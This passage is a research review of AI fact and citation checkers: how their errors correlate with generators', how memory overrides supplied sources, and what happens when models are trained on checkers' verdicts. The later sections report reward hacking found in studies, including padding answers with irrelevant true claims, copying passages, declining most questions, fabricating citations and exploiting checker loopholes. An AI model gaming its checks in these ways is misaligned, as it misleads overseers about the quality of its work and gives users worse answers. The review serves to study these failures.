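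For checks that end in a right or wrong verdict, researchers usually measure sharing with a correlation. They write down a 1 for each item that a checker gets wrong and a 0 for each that it gets right, and then correlate the lists of two checkers. The result, *ρ*, is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the checkers fail on exactly the same items. If *n* checkers have an average pairwise correlation of *ρ*, then:

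effective number of checkers = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

The formula comes from survey statistics. Averaging *n* independent votes divides the variance of one vote by *n*, but averaging correlated votes divides it by less. The effective number is the size of the independent panel that would give an equally precise average. It never exceeds 1/*ρ*, however many checkers the panel has.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this to nine models from seven model families. The models read 1,000 pairs of short texts and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and a model was counted as wrong if it disagreed with their most common answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. Adding more models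 with equally correlated errors could not raise that number above about 2.6.

A majority vote of the nine models was 72.0% accurate, about the same as the best single model (71.8%). If the models had kept their individual error rates but made errors independently, the vote would have been about 94% accurate. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. With independent errors, the expected share of wrong answers would have been about 0.02%.

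Newer and more accurate models don't necessarily share fewer errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on a preference task, in which a model picks the better of two responses. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time. But their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent models, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would. Using models from different companies didn't help much, because frontier models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for three Gemini models.

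The 7.7 sounds worse than it is, because errors that are rare for each model would almost never coincide by chance. With the same correlation, two checkers that each fail 30% of the time fail together only 2.3 times as often as independent ones would. Suppose that each passes 30% of bad claims. If they were independent, both would pass 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of them. With a correlation of 0.56 on the bad claims, both pass:

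0.3² + 0.56 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21

So about 21% of bad claims get past both checkers. If each checker also passes 90% of good claims, independently of the other, a pass from one has a signal value of 3. A pass from both has a signal value of 3.9, compared with 9 if the checkers were also independent on bad claims. Requiring a second pass therefore adds fairly little signal, and it wrongly flags more good claims.

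This example uses 0.56 as the correlation on bad claims, but nobody has measured that correlation for citations. Preference tasks don't distinguish false passes from false flags, and Kohli's figure pools several kinds of mistake. Two support checkers could share most of their false flags and few of their false passes, or the reverse.

Mistakes in the answer key also raise the measured correlation, because accurate models will all disagree with a wrong label. Suppose two models are each wrong on 4% of pairs, independently, and 4% of the labels are also wrong. Each model will appear to be wrong 7.7% of the time, and their errors will have a correlation of about 0.46, even though their real errors are independent. When Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of bad labels by flipping up to 10% of them at random, the average correlation rose only from 0.21 to 0.23. But they tested this on a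 panel of small models that were wrong more than a third of the time, and a few bad labels make little difference at that error rate. The 0.56 for the three frontier models may therefore be too high.

### Accuracy and independence

A panel can be accurate even when its effective number is low. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) ran a panel at Amazon on a task that closely resembles a support check. Seven models, each with three prompts, read a product description and decided whether it supported a particular value. For example, a title containing "Silver Finish" supports the colour silver, contradicts black and leaves the weight unknown. The 21 configurations had an average error correlation of 0.36, so they were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. Yet the majority vote agreed with the final labels 95.0% of the time, and no single configuration did better.

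An expert also reviewed 100 products on which all 21 configurations had agreed and overturned none of the verdicts. This error rate is much lower than the 9.1% on Kohli's unanimous items, though with only 100 cases the true rate could still be about 3%. The sample was also favourable, because it came from products where the panel agreed with the label from the program that generated the data.

The table compares this panel with Kohli's and with three of those that Hossain and colleagues tested on the same 400 pairs of responses:

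| Panel | Question | Average correlation | Effective number | Majority-vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 models from 7 families | Does one text imply the other? | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% |
| 7 models with 3 prompts each | Does the description support the value? | 0.36 | 2.6 | 95.0% |
| 5 small open models | Which response is better? | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| 3 frontier models | Which response is better? | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
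| 6 frontier and 5 small models | Which response is better? | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The last panel is the most independent because frontier and small models rarely made the same mistakes (their average correlation was 0.07). It was still slightly less accurate than the three frontier models alone because the small models were wrong so often. Anyone choosing checkers should probably prioritize accuracy and use the effective number to avoid counting every vote as new evidence.

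Checkers of a different kind can still share language models' errors. Jev, the model at the top of the LLM-AggreFact ranking, returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no reasoning. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared it with three fast, cheap language models on rubrics for essays, dialogues and chatbot answers. On the items where Jev was most confident and wrong, 96% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the errors were independent. The language models repeated 86.5% of the confident errors made by Perplexity's Decider, which has a similar design. Sending uncertain cases from either model to a language model saved money but raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single checker.

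Some of these "errors" may be differences of convention. The labels were often rounded averages of several people's ratings, and on most panels with graded scales, both Jev and the language models rated more harshly than the human raters. Similarly, checkers may all draw the line between full and partial support in the same place, while the people who wrote the answer key may draw it somewhere else.

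### A checker judging its own mistakes

A model may overrate text that it or a related model wrote, which researchers call self-preference. The cause could be that the model favours its own style, or that the checker and the generator have the same wrong information. Kim and colleagues demonstrated the second possibility by using one model's answers as the answer key for others. Each model used as a judge in this way overrated less accurate models, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. The effect was often larger for models from the same company. Judges also underrated more accurate models, because they marked right answers as wrong when their own answers were wrong.

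Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, measured the link more directly. They gave six small open models questions about medical images, then asked each model to judge its own answers in a new session. The models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. This could mean that they accept nearly everything, so the researchers also had each model judge the wrong answers of all six, without saying which model wrote them. They then used a statistical model to separate three influences on acceptance: how lenient each checker was, how convincing each generator's errors were, and whether the checker and the generator were the same model.

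All six models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than comparable ones from elsewhere, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. If a model accepted 60% of comparable wrong answers from elsewhere, it would accept 78% of its own at an odds ratio of 2.32, and 93% at 8.53.

When a model answered a question wrongly and then answered it again without seeing its first attempt, it repeated the error or gave a compatible answer 79% of the time. It therefore often misread the image in the same way twice, which a preference for its own style can't easily explain. A generator asked to "check again" from scratch would be prone to repeating its errors in the same way.

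Jin and colleagues had more success with a narrower question. They compared the original answer with a fresh attempt, identified one visible detail on which the two differed, and asked the model about that detail without showing it either answer. This withdrew 23.9% of the false passes but also 12.1% of the correct ones, so the odds that a remaining pass is correct rose by a factor of only about 1.16 (0.879/0.761). Their full method works on the same principle and reduced false passes by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that merely ignored the proposed answer. A citation checker could do the same by asking the model what figure the source gives before showing it the claim, though Jin and colleagues didn't test this.

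The size of these effects probably won't be the same for citations. Reading a scan is difficult for a small model, and the same researchers found that false passes were 22 to 34 percentage points more common on medical images than on general ones. A support checker is usually given the relevant text. But the effects may well go in the same direction when the difficulty lies in interpretation, such as judging whether evidence about hospital patients applies to patients at home.

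A model used as a checker can sometimes catch a factual mistake that it might have made as a generator, because recognising a fact is easier than recalling it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on sentences about invented facts, such as which substance cures a made-up disease. The models learned to tell right answers from wrong ones before they could produce the right answers themselves. When training moved on to unrelated material, they also kept the ability to recognise right answers for longer than the ability to produce them.

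In the same experiments, after a model had learned one answer, the researchers trained it on sentences that gave a different one. The model then produced only the new answer, but accepted both when asked to check them. None of the training sentences had said that the old answer was wrong. Publications often don't say so either, so a checker that works from memory might pass a claim that later research has overturned, even if the same model would no longer write it.

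### Whether reading the source breaks the link

Shared errors would matter much less if checkers stopped making them when given the source. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) tested this by giving three small models the same claims with and without evidence. The claims came from a fact-checking dataset based on Wikipedia, and the researchers made false versions by changing a number or a name.

When it worked from memory, the panel was almost useless at checking numbers. A majority passed 43% of the claims with a wrong number and 58% of the true ones, so a pass had a signal value of only 1.4. All three models passed 15.9% of the false claims that GPT-4o had been able to detect, about three times as many as they would if their errors were independent. When the models could see a trusted reference, unanimous false passes fell to zero and the majority vote made no errors of either kind. The results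 for altered names were equally good.

These claims were easy to check, because each reference directly contradicted the false version. Zhou and Lin therefore also tested 190 false claims about scientific findings, using evidence that nobody had written to match the claims. All three models passed the same 10 false claims from memory, but no false claim passed all three after they read either the relevant sentences or the whole abstract. The models still shared some errors on the false claims, with an average correlation of 0.25 when they saw the sentences and 0.11 when they saw the abstract, but each model passed too few false claims for all three to pass the same one.

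Larger models needed the evidence just as much. A panel of two models with about 70 billion parameters and one with 27 billion unanimously passed 21 of the 190 false claims from memory, twice as many as the small panel. After the models had read the abstracts, a majority of the panel passed only 2.

In practice, somebody has to find the evidence first. Zhou and Lin replaced the trusted references with the results of a basic keyword search and applied a two-stage procedure, in which the panel first voted from memory and then voted again, with the search results, on the claims it had accepted:

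| Evidence for the second vote | False claims passed | True claims passed | Signal value of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first vote only) | 21.1% | 59.5% | 2.8 |
| Best-matching sentence | 1.6% | 29.5% | about 18 |
| Three best-matching sentences | 2.1% | 32.6% | about 16 |

The search made a pass far more informative, but it also halved the share of true claims that passed. It found relevant evidence for only 30% of the false claims when it returned one sentence, and 44% when it returned three. The models must therefore have rejected many false claims because the search returned nothing to support them, and they rejected many true claims for the same reason. An honest author's claim could be rejected this way if its source is behind a paywall. The signal values are also rough, since 1.6% of 190 is only three claims.

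Evidence can even make a checker miss errors. In one control test, the false claims contradicted themselves, so a reader could reject them without a source. Judging from memory, the models passed 1.3% of these claims by majority vote. When they saw a reference for every claim, they passed 14%, possibly because they compared the claim with the reference and overlooked the contradiction within the claim.

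Kohli's results seem to conflict with these, since Kohli's nine models were given both texts and still made the same mistakes. But the items were different. Kohli chose equal numbers of pairs with low, medium and high disagreement among the hundred people, so many of the pairs had no clear answer.

Ambiguous items make even independent readers look as if they share errors, and human judgments give an idea of how large this effect is. Kohli simulated panels of ten people by drawing labels at random from the hundred human labels for each item. Depending on the dataset, these panels were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent people. By the formula above, that is an average correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the models. Because the labels were drawn independently, the correlation among the simulated people must come from the items themselves.

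Ambiguity doesn't seem to explain all the shared errors. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones. However, the comparison favours people, because their majority vote defines the right answer. If the models all applied a stricter definition of implication than most people do, Kohli's method would count every resulting disagreement with the majority as a shared error.

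The type of mistake also matters for citations. In 51% of the wrong answers on items that all nine models got wrong, the model reported a contradiction. A support check would reject the citation in these cases, which is correct if the source doesn't address the claim and a false flag if the source supports it. Neither outcome is a false pass, so many of the shared errors that Kohli found would frustrate authors without misleading readers.

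The experiments suggest that letting a checker read the source removes most of the errors that come from ignorance it shares with the generator. Reading the source does less to prevent errors from shared habits of interpretation, which matter most when a source nearly supports a claim. None of these studies used misattributions that a generator had produced by accident, so it is still unknown how strongly generator and checker errors correlate on those.

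### When memory overrides the source

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models rely on a source in the prompt. In *Judging Against the Reference*, they asked 13 models to grade answers against a supplied reference answer, and then changed the reference. For example, if the original answer was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, the new reference might be another goalkeeper or someone unrelated to football. The models were supposed to accept any answer that matched the reference, whether or not it was true.

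On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the reference was replaced with a random answer of the same type, and from 99.1% to 77.1% when it was replaced with a plausible one. GPT-5 lost less than 3 points on every dataset. Training a model to reason also helped. On science questions with random replacements, the standard version of Qwen-3-30B fell to 49.3%, while the version that reasons before answering fell only to 85.2%. Prompting models to think step by step or follow the reference didn't solve the problem.

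The models could compare the two answers. When Lee and colleagues replaced the reference with the answer the model itself would have given, the drop almost disappeared. The drop came from a conflict between the reference and the model's memory, which was worse when the new reference named someone famous.

Most of the errors came from rejecting answers that matched the changed reference. A citation checker that made this error would wrongly flag an accurate report of a surprising source. This could be a serious nuisance in research, where people often cite a paper because its result was unexpected. It threatens readers less than the opposite error, where the checker passes a familiar claim that the source does not support.

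GPT-5 often made that opposite error on the wrong pages in Verma's legal test, but this needn't conflict with its good performance here. Lee and colleagues used references that directly contradicted the model's memory, while the wrong page in a court opinion usually just doesn't mention the point. A model may follow a source that contradicts its memory and still use its memory to fill in what a source leaves out. The references in the grading test were also only a few words long, so the model had little to overlook.

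A recent model that judged longer text showed a smaller effect. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had nine models turn structured data about Czech and Slovak topics into sentences. Some of the data was true, some had names and dates swapped, and some was fictional. The language model Kimi K3 then rated how faithful each sentence was to the data, from 1 to 5. On a sample that people also rated, Kimi's scores were higher than the human scores by 0.35 points when the data was true, but by only 0.16 points when it had been altered.

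A difference of 0.19 points would rarely change a verdict. It may not come from memory either, because the judges couldn't reliably tell which sentences were based on altered facts when the researchers asked them. The choice of judge mattered more. DeepSeek V4 Pro's estimate of the penalty for altered data was more than three times Kimi's. A researcher who used only DeepSeek would have concluded that the generators were distorting facts that conflicted with their memory, when much of the apparent distortion came from the judge.

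### When the source itself is wrong

A checker can follow its evidence faithfully and still repeat the generator's mistake if both use the same incomplete record. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) studied this in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* using internet standards, which newer documents often replace. They wrote answers that cited a replaced standard as if it were still current. They gave four models the titles, dates and abstracts of both the old and the new document, without any sentence that stated the replacement. In some conditions, they also provided a line from a register of replacements. They had removed half of the register's entries, so for 24 of the bad answers it wrongly listed the old standard as still in force.

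| Model | Bad answers caught from the texts alone (of 24) | Caught with the incomplete register (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

All four models did worse with the extra information, usually passing the answer without comment. Changing the line to "no replacement recorded", which was true, didn't help. A warning that the register was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for the first three models, though only the gains for Gemini and GPT-5.5 were statistically reliable. The warning also brought back false flags on old standards that a newer document had updated without replacing.

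The closest parallel for citations is a check for retractions. If a database lacks a paper's retraction notice, a generator that uses the database may cite the paper, and a checker that uses the same database may pass the citation, even when other evidence in the prompt should raise doubts. This is an extrapolation, because Shah and colleagues tested only the checkers, on one collection of documents. But many citation tools query the same few databases, and running several of these tools won't reveal a gap those databases share.

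Sometimes the cited source is itself written by a language model. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, then ran the pages they cited through Pangram, an AI-text detector. Pangram classified about 16% of the cited pages as AI-generated, with the highest share on environmental questions. The detector can make mistakes. An AI-written page may also be accurate, and the study didn't measure how often these pages were wrong.

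Pages written by language models weaken the case for grounded checking. Suppose a model writes a page from memory and gets a fact wrong. A second model cites the page for that fact, and a third confirms that the page supports it. The support check is correct, but the reader has learned only that one model produced the statement. If the three models had similar training data, they may all have repeated the same error, and reading the source would not expose it.

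Errors in sources limit what any support check can achieve, whoever wrote the source. If 10% of false statements accurately repeat an error in the work they cite, even a perfect support check will pass that 10%, so a pass can multiply the odds that a statement is true by at most 10. A truth check could do better only if it finds evidence with a separate origin. The many papers that repeat the 1980 letter on addiction do not provide such evidence, because they all trace back to the letter.

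## Experiments that reward or correct a model with the checker's verdict

Training on a checker's verdicts changes the generator's weights, so the generator can adapt to the checker as the senders in the formal models do. In reinforcement learning, the generator writes several answers to the same question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. If the score comes from a citation checker, the generator may learn to cite better sources, or it may learn some other way to get its citations accepted. A developer can also show the generator the verdict and have it revise its answer, without changing the weights.

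### Rewards for citations that nobody checks

If graders never look up the references, a model gets as much reward for an invented one as for a real one. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) looked for signs that this has taught models to fabricate references. The main analysis covers twelve open models, four from each of three families. In each family, one is a base model, trained only to predict text, and the other three have had increasing amounts of post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers that graders prefer.

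The models answered 900 questions about US federal case law, science and medicine. A third of the questions concerned well-known works, a third concerned real works with few citations, and a third had no correct reference at all. Naboulsi registered the predictions before running any model and counted an answer as fabricated if it contained at least one fabricated reference:

| Models | Plain question | Request for at least two citations |
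|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% |

Asking for citations raised fabrication by 39.5 percentage points in the post-trained models and lowered it by 8.3 points in the base models. When the prompt asked for a long answer but didn't mention sources, the post-trained models fabricated in about 45% of answers, so length alone doesn't explain the increase.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Naboulsi used an AI judge with web search to settle most of the doubtful references, and about a fifth of the references that this process called fabricated in a hand-labelled sample were real. Before a correction to the "real" verdicts, the difference was 33.5 points. Answers to the citation prompt also contained more references, which gave each answer more chances to include a bad one. Adjusting for the number of references reduced the odds ratio for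 the difference from about 100 to about 9.

The result for base models is even weaker. They seldom cite anything, so a low fabrication rate partly reflects their failure to follow the instruction. When Naboulsi added three more models, the new base model, Qwen2.5-72B, fabricated in 72% of answers when asked for citations and 48% when not asked. The difference between post-trained and base models fell to 41.5 points.

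A model that has learned to follow instructions will supply two citations whether or not it can recall any real ones, so the same pattern could appear without any reward for fake references. Most of the rise in fabrication appeared after the first stage of post-training, in which models imitate example answers. Later stages, which use preferences and rewards, added less. Naboulsi had also predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most on questions about obscure works, where a real answer exists but the model probably can't recall it. Fabrication on these questions rose from 4.8% to 56.7%, but it rose about as steeply on questions about well-known works.

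Naboulsi also built a simple preference model that used only the number of citations, their format, and how plausible the author and venue names looked. It favoured post-trained answers over base ones 86% of the time, but the preference nearly vanished among pairs with equal numbers of citations, so it depended mostly on the citation count. A grader that counts sources without opening them would therefore favour the models that fabricate more. The result doesn't show that developers use such graders, and only an experiment that changed the reward during training could establish that the reward causes the fabrication.

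More realistic graders seem to make little use of links. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as graders of research reports. The graders had to pick the best of two to four reports of similar length, and detailed rubrics and human review determined the right answer. Deleting every web address from the reports barely changed how often the graders chose correctly.

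The graders could still mistake specific detail for evidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared a report with 40 real references to one that had none but mentioned a "60.82% power reduction" and a paper in *Nature Communications*. It chose the second report for its specificity, while acknowledging that the citations might not be real. This wasn't the graders' main weakness, since only 4 of the 52 errors that Liu and colleagues analysed by hand involved overlooking missing or fictional sources. But training a generator on such verdicts would do little to reward checkable sources.

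### Correcting references with a lookup tool

Checks that a source exists are the easiest to build into the writing process. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three commercial models a program that tests web links. The program requests the page and, if the server reports that it doesn't exist, searches the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If the archive has no copy, the link was probably invented; otherwise it probably worked once. The models could check their links repeatedly and revise their answers to 435 questions written by experts.

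| Model | Broken links without the tool | Broken links with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The true rates with the tool are probably somewhat higher, because the program couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the final links, often because a site blocked automated requests or required payment. When Rao and colleagues opened 600 unclassified links in a real browser, 11% still failed. If that rate applies to GPT-5.1, whose unclassified share was about 20%, another 2% of its links were broken, which would still leave its total far below 16%.

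Some of the improvement may come from leaving links out. GPT-5.1 cited 11 links per question with the tool, compared with 46 in a larger test without it, although the two tests differed in other ways. The tool also helps only if the model acts on its verdicts. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already rejected, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers were still broken.

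This corrects only one kind of error. A model can pass the program's check by replacing an invented link with any live page, even one unrelated to the claim. The experiment didn't test whether the replacement sources supported the claims.

*FineRef* (2026) extends self-correction to whether sources support the claims they are cited for, and trains the model to do it. The model writes a draft, classifies the errors in its citations and revises them. It is rewarded for classifying errors correctly and for improving on the draft. FineRef also rewards the quality of the first draft, which should discourage the model from starting with a bad one to make the improvement larger.

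### Rewarding citations and claims that pass

Developers were rewarding models for cited answers before today's research agents existed. Leung and colleagues trace the practice to WebGPT, an OpenAI system trained on people's preferences between answers with citations. More recent systems use automatic checks, which take few enough resources to run on every answer a model gives during training.

*DR Tulu* (2025) rewards a research agent for the share of its citations that point to something it retrieved, and for a combination of citation recall and precision like the one in ALCE. To compute the second reward, a language model reads the passages cited for each claim and gives 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. It separately judges whether the passages are relevant. It also decides whether each uncited claim needed a citation, which discourages the agent from leaving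 risky claims uncited.

Rewarding coverage creates the opposite incentive, to cite everything. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) calls this "citation hacking". Its reward function gives a search agent credit when the cited documents contain every step needed to reach the answer, and subtracts a penalty for irrelevant documents.

*ATTRICITE* (2026) rewards a small model only if it selects the paper that an author cited, without checking whether that paper supports the claim. The model reads a passage from a published paper with a citation missing and has to choose from papers it has found through Semantic Scholar, so it can't invent one. The reward treats the author's choice as correct, so a model trained on the papers that misuse the 1980 letter on addiction would be rewarded for making the same misattribution.

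The largest reported gain comes from rewarding a model for passing truth checks. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) used a faster version of VeriScore to score answers during training. When they rewarded only the share of claims that were supported, the model learned to write short answers. When they also rewarded detail, answers could drift off topic. Asked who Leon Wildes is, an early model identified him as an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

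Their final reward therefore has three parts. If an answer makes *T* claims and *F* of them have support:

reward = *F* / (*T* + 1) + *λ* log(1 + *F*) + *μ* × (1 if a grader prefers the answer to a reference answer, otherwise 0)

The constants *λ* and *μ* set the importance of detail and overall quality. Across six benchmarks, training with this reward raised the share of supported claims by 23.1 percentage points on average and the number of supported claims by 23%. A grader also preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's at least half the time.

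An independent attempt to reproduce this result was much less encouraging, though it used only a tenth of the published training steps. The share of supported claims in biographies rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%, and the number of supported claims fell. The attempt was part of *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, which rebuilt five training methods and reproduced none of them completely. The researchers also trained one small model with each method and compared the results on the same tests. They found almost no reliable gains over the same model without that training.

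### Passing without getting better

The reproduction also illustrates how a generator can raise its factuality score with unhelpful statements, because VeriScore credits a supported claim even if it is irrelevant or repeats an earlier one. Suppose an answer has 5 supported claims out of 10, so the first part of the reward is 5/11, or 0.45. Adding ten supported but irrelevant claims about immigration law raises it to 15/21, or 0.71, without correcting any of the five unsupported claims.

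In the reproduction, 36% of the biographies by the model trained with this reward contained true but irrelevant claims, and its reward rose with the number of such claims. This is evidence that the reward encourages padding, but it doesn't show that the model learned to pad more, because the other models that wrote at length padded their biographies about as often or slightly more often. A model trained with another method, FAITH, had the highest precision on biographies because it wrote almost nothing, averaging 0.4 supported claims per answer.

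A reward for support has a similar weakness. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, trained models to maximise the share of sentences that a version of MiniCheck finds supported by the retrieved passages. As in ALCE, copying almost guarantees a pass. The table shows what one model, Qwen3.5-9B, learned:

| Training | Supported sentences (the reward) | Copied words | Words per answer | Questions declined | Expected answer included |
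|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Support reward | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 0% | 27.6% |
| With a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

The support reward nearly eliminated the errors that the checker could detect, but it made the model's answers less useful. Each penalty suppressed copying, but the model could still raise its score in other ways. With the copying penalty, it declined most questions, and two-thirds of its sentences were empty, meaning that the question alone supported them. For example, it answered a question about a song with "The song was released."

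Pham and colleagues changed the reward so that a sentence receives credit only if the model wrote it instead of copying it, it adds something to the question, and the passages support it. Their method also compares individual sentences, whereas the usual method gives every sentence in an answer the same credit. In the median comparison across four models and five datasets, their method reduced the error rate of self-written sentences by 38% and increased the number of supported ones by 46%. The trained models scored lower on the original reward than most of the alternatives, but two AI judges preferred their answers.

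The method rewards supported sentences but never rewards declining to answer, so the models declined less often, even when the passages didn't contain the answer.

These shortcuts work even when the checker judges every sentence correctly. The copied sentences have support, and the facts about immigration law are true. In the reproduction study, two people labelled 300 claims, and where they agreed, VeriScore was right on 97% of the claims it accepted. A more accurate checker wouldn't fix the problem, which comes from treating the total as a measure of a good answer.

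### Errors that survive the checker

A false pass is a different problem, because the generator earns a reward for something wrong. How much damage this does depends partly on whether the generator can produce such passes at will. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies, mostly on mathematics and code, and found that random mistakes usually just slow learning. In a simple model, the strength of the training signal is proportional to:

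1 − false-pass rate − false-flag rate

The training signal is a difference between pass rates, whereas signal value is a ratio, so the best checker for a reader isn't necessarily the best for training. In the test of citation judges by Leung and colleagues, a pass from GPT-OSS-120B was more informative than one from GPT-5.4-mini, but its many false flags would give it a training signal of about 0.51, compared with 0.68 for GPT-5.4-mini. Models can learn from verdicts with many errors if the errors are random. In one study in the review, reversing the rewards on 40% of the questions reduced a model's final score on a mathematics test only from 75.9% to 72.0%.

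The calculation no longer holds when the generator learns what triggers a false pass. In another experiment, a checker wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python". Training against it left the model with 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% when the checker was sound. A checker's error rate on a fixed test set can therefore be a poor guide to whether it is safe to use as a reward, because a rare mistake becomes common once training rewards the answers that trigger it.

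In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a task in which a program can calculate the exact quality of an explanation. A set of rules decides whether to allow or block an action, using ten features such as the user's role, and the model has to name the features that determined the decision. One imperfect checker tested only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision, so naming extra ones never lowered the score. The model learned to name about eight features when three were enough. Its score from this checker reached 0.94, while the true quality of its explanations fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training with the exact score instead raised quality to 0.87.

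Citing every retrieved document exploits the same gap as naming every feature. Arunkumar and colleagues could predict the problem by giving the checker pairs of explanations and counting how often it preferred the worse one. Some imperfect checkers, including a language model used as a judge, did no harm because they mostly ranked the explanations correctly.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured exploitation in long answers about medicine and science. The reward came from a checker that decided which items on a rubric each answer satisfied. They compared a weak checker, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, they took the items that the checker had newly started to accept and calculated the share, weighted by importance, that three frontier models all rejected:

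| Checker used for training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

Part of the rise with the weak checker may be a measurement artifact. Once an answer stops improving, few of the newly accepted items reflect real progress, so a larger share come from random changes in the checker's verdicts. But this can't explain the whole rise, because the weak checker's scores kept rising after the frontier models' had levelled off. On a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak checker lost a quarter of its gain by the end of training, while the model trained with the strong one was still improving.

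The false passes resemble those of citation checkers. In 36%, the answer met only part of a requirement with several parts. In 35%, the checker gave credit for something the answer didn't state, and in the remaining 29% it accepted too loose a match, such as an answer on the right general topic. The strong checker produced only about a seventh as many false passes, but in nearly the same proportions. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test citations, but a generator trained on citation verdicts would probably keep its partially supported claims and near-miss sources, because a checker that makes these errors would pass them.

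The earlier calculation from the legal citation test used a mixture of bad citations, 90% to unrelated cases and 10% to the wrong page, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed about 7% of them. If a draft had 100 such citations and the generator replaced every flagged one with a good one, about seven bad citations would remain, nearly all of them to the wrong page.

That would be a large improvement. But if the checker's verdicts are consistent, every citation in the corrected text now passes, including the seven that are still bad. A pass from the same checker would then have a signal value of 1, so the reader gets fewer bad citations but can't find the remaining ones by running the checker again.

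### Using a second checker to find the gap

A second checker that played no part in training or correction can reveal the first checker's false passes, as the three frontier models did for GPT-4o-mini, but only when the two don't make the same mistake. Mahmoud and colleagues counted an item as exploited only when all three models rejected it, so they missed any false pass that at least one of the three also accepted.

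Using different software for the final test doesn't by itself make that checker independent of the one used in training. Chen and colleagues trained with their fast version of VeriScore and used the original for the final test. This guards against a generator that exploits a quirk of one version. But both versions work in the same way and ignore whether a claim is relevant, so padding would raise the score on both.

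A second support check also misses shortcuts that don't involve false passes. In the experiments by Pham and colleagues, a held-out model from another family judged the self-written sentences. It found errors in 4.7% of the original Qwen3.5-9B's sentences and only 0.9% of those from the version trained with a penalty for copying, but that version declined 80% of the questions. The researchers noticed the problem because they also measured refusals, length, copying and empty sentences. To test their own method without an automatic judge, they had people check sentences from Llama-3.1-8B before and after training. The annotators found 33.2% of the sentences unsupported before training and 24.8% after.

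Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar limit with their stronger checker. Frontier models judging with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but those judging without it preferred the original model's. Training had made the answers more complete according to the rubric, but less factually accurate, relevant and concise. Another checker using the same rubric would still have rated the trained model's answers higher.

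## Audits of citations in AI products

Auditors measure how often AI products give bad citations by collecting the products' answers and having people or another model judge the citations. Audits define failure differently, and some count sentences while others count citations or whole answers, so their rates aren't comparable.

### Answers checked by people

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, put 1,450 queries to each of four search engines that write answers with citations. The queries ranged from old Google searches to essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. Thirty-four trained annotators read the answers and the cited pages, using the definition of support from Rashkin and colleagues. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence. In a sample that three people judged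 separately, any two of them agreed more than 82% of the time.

| Search engine | Sentences with full support | Citations that support their sentence | Helpfulness rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

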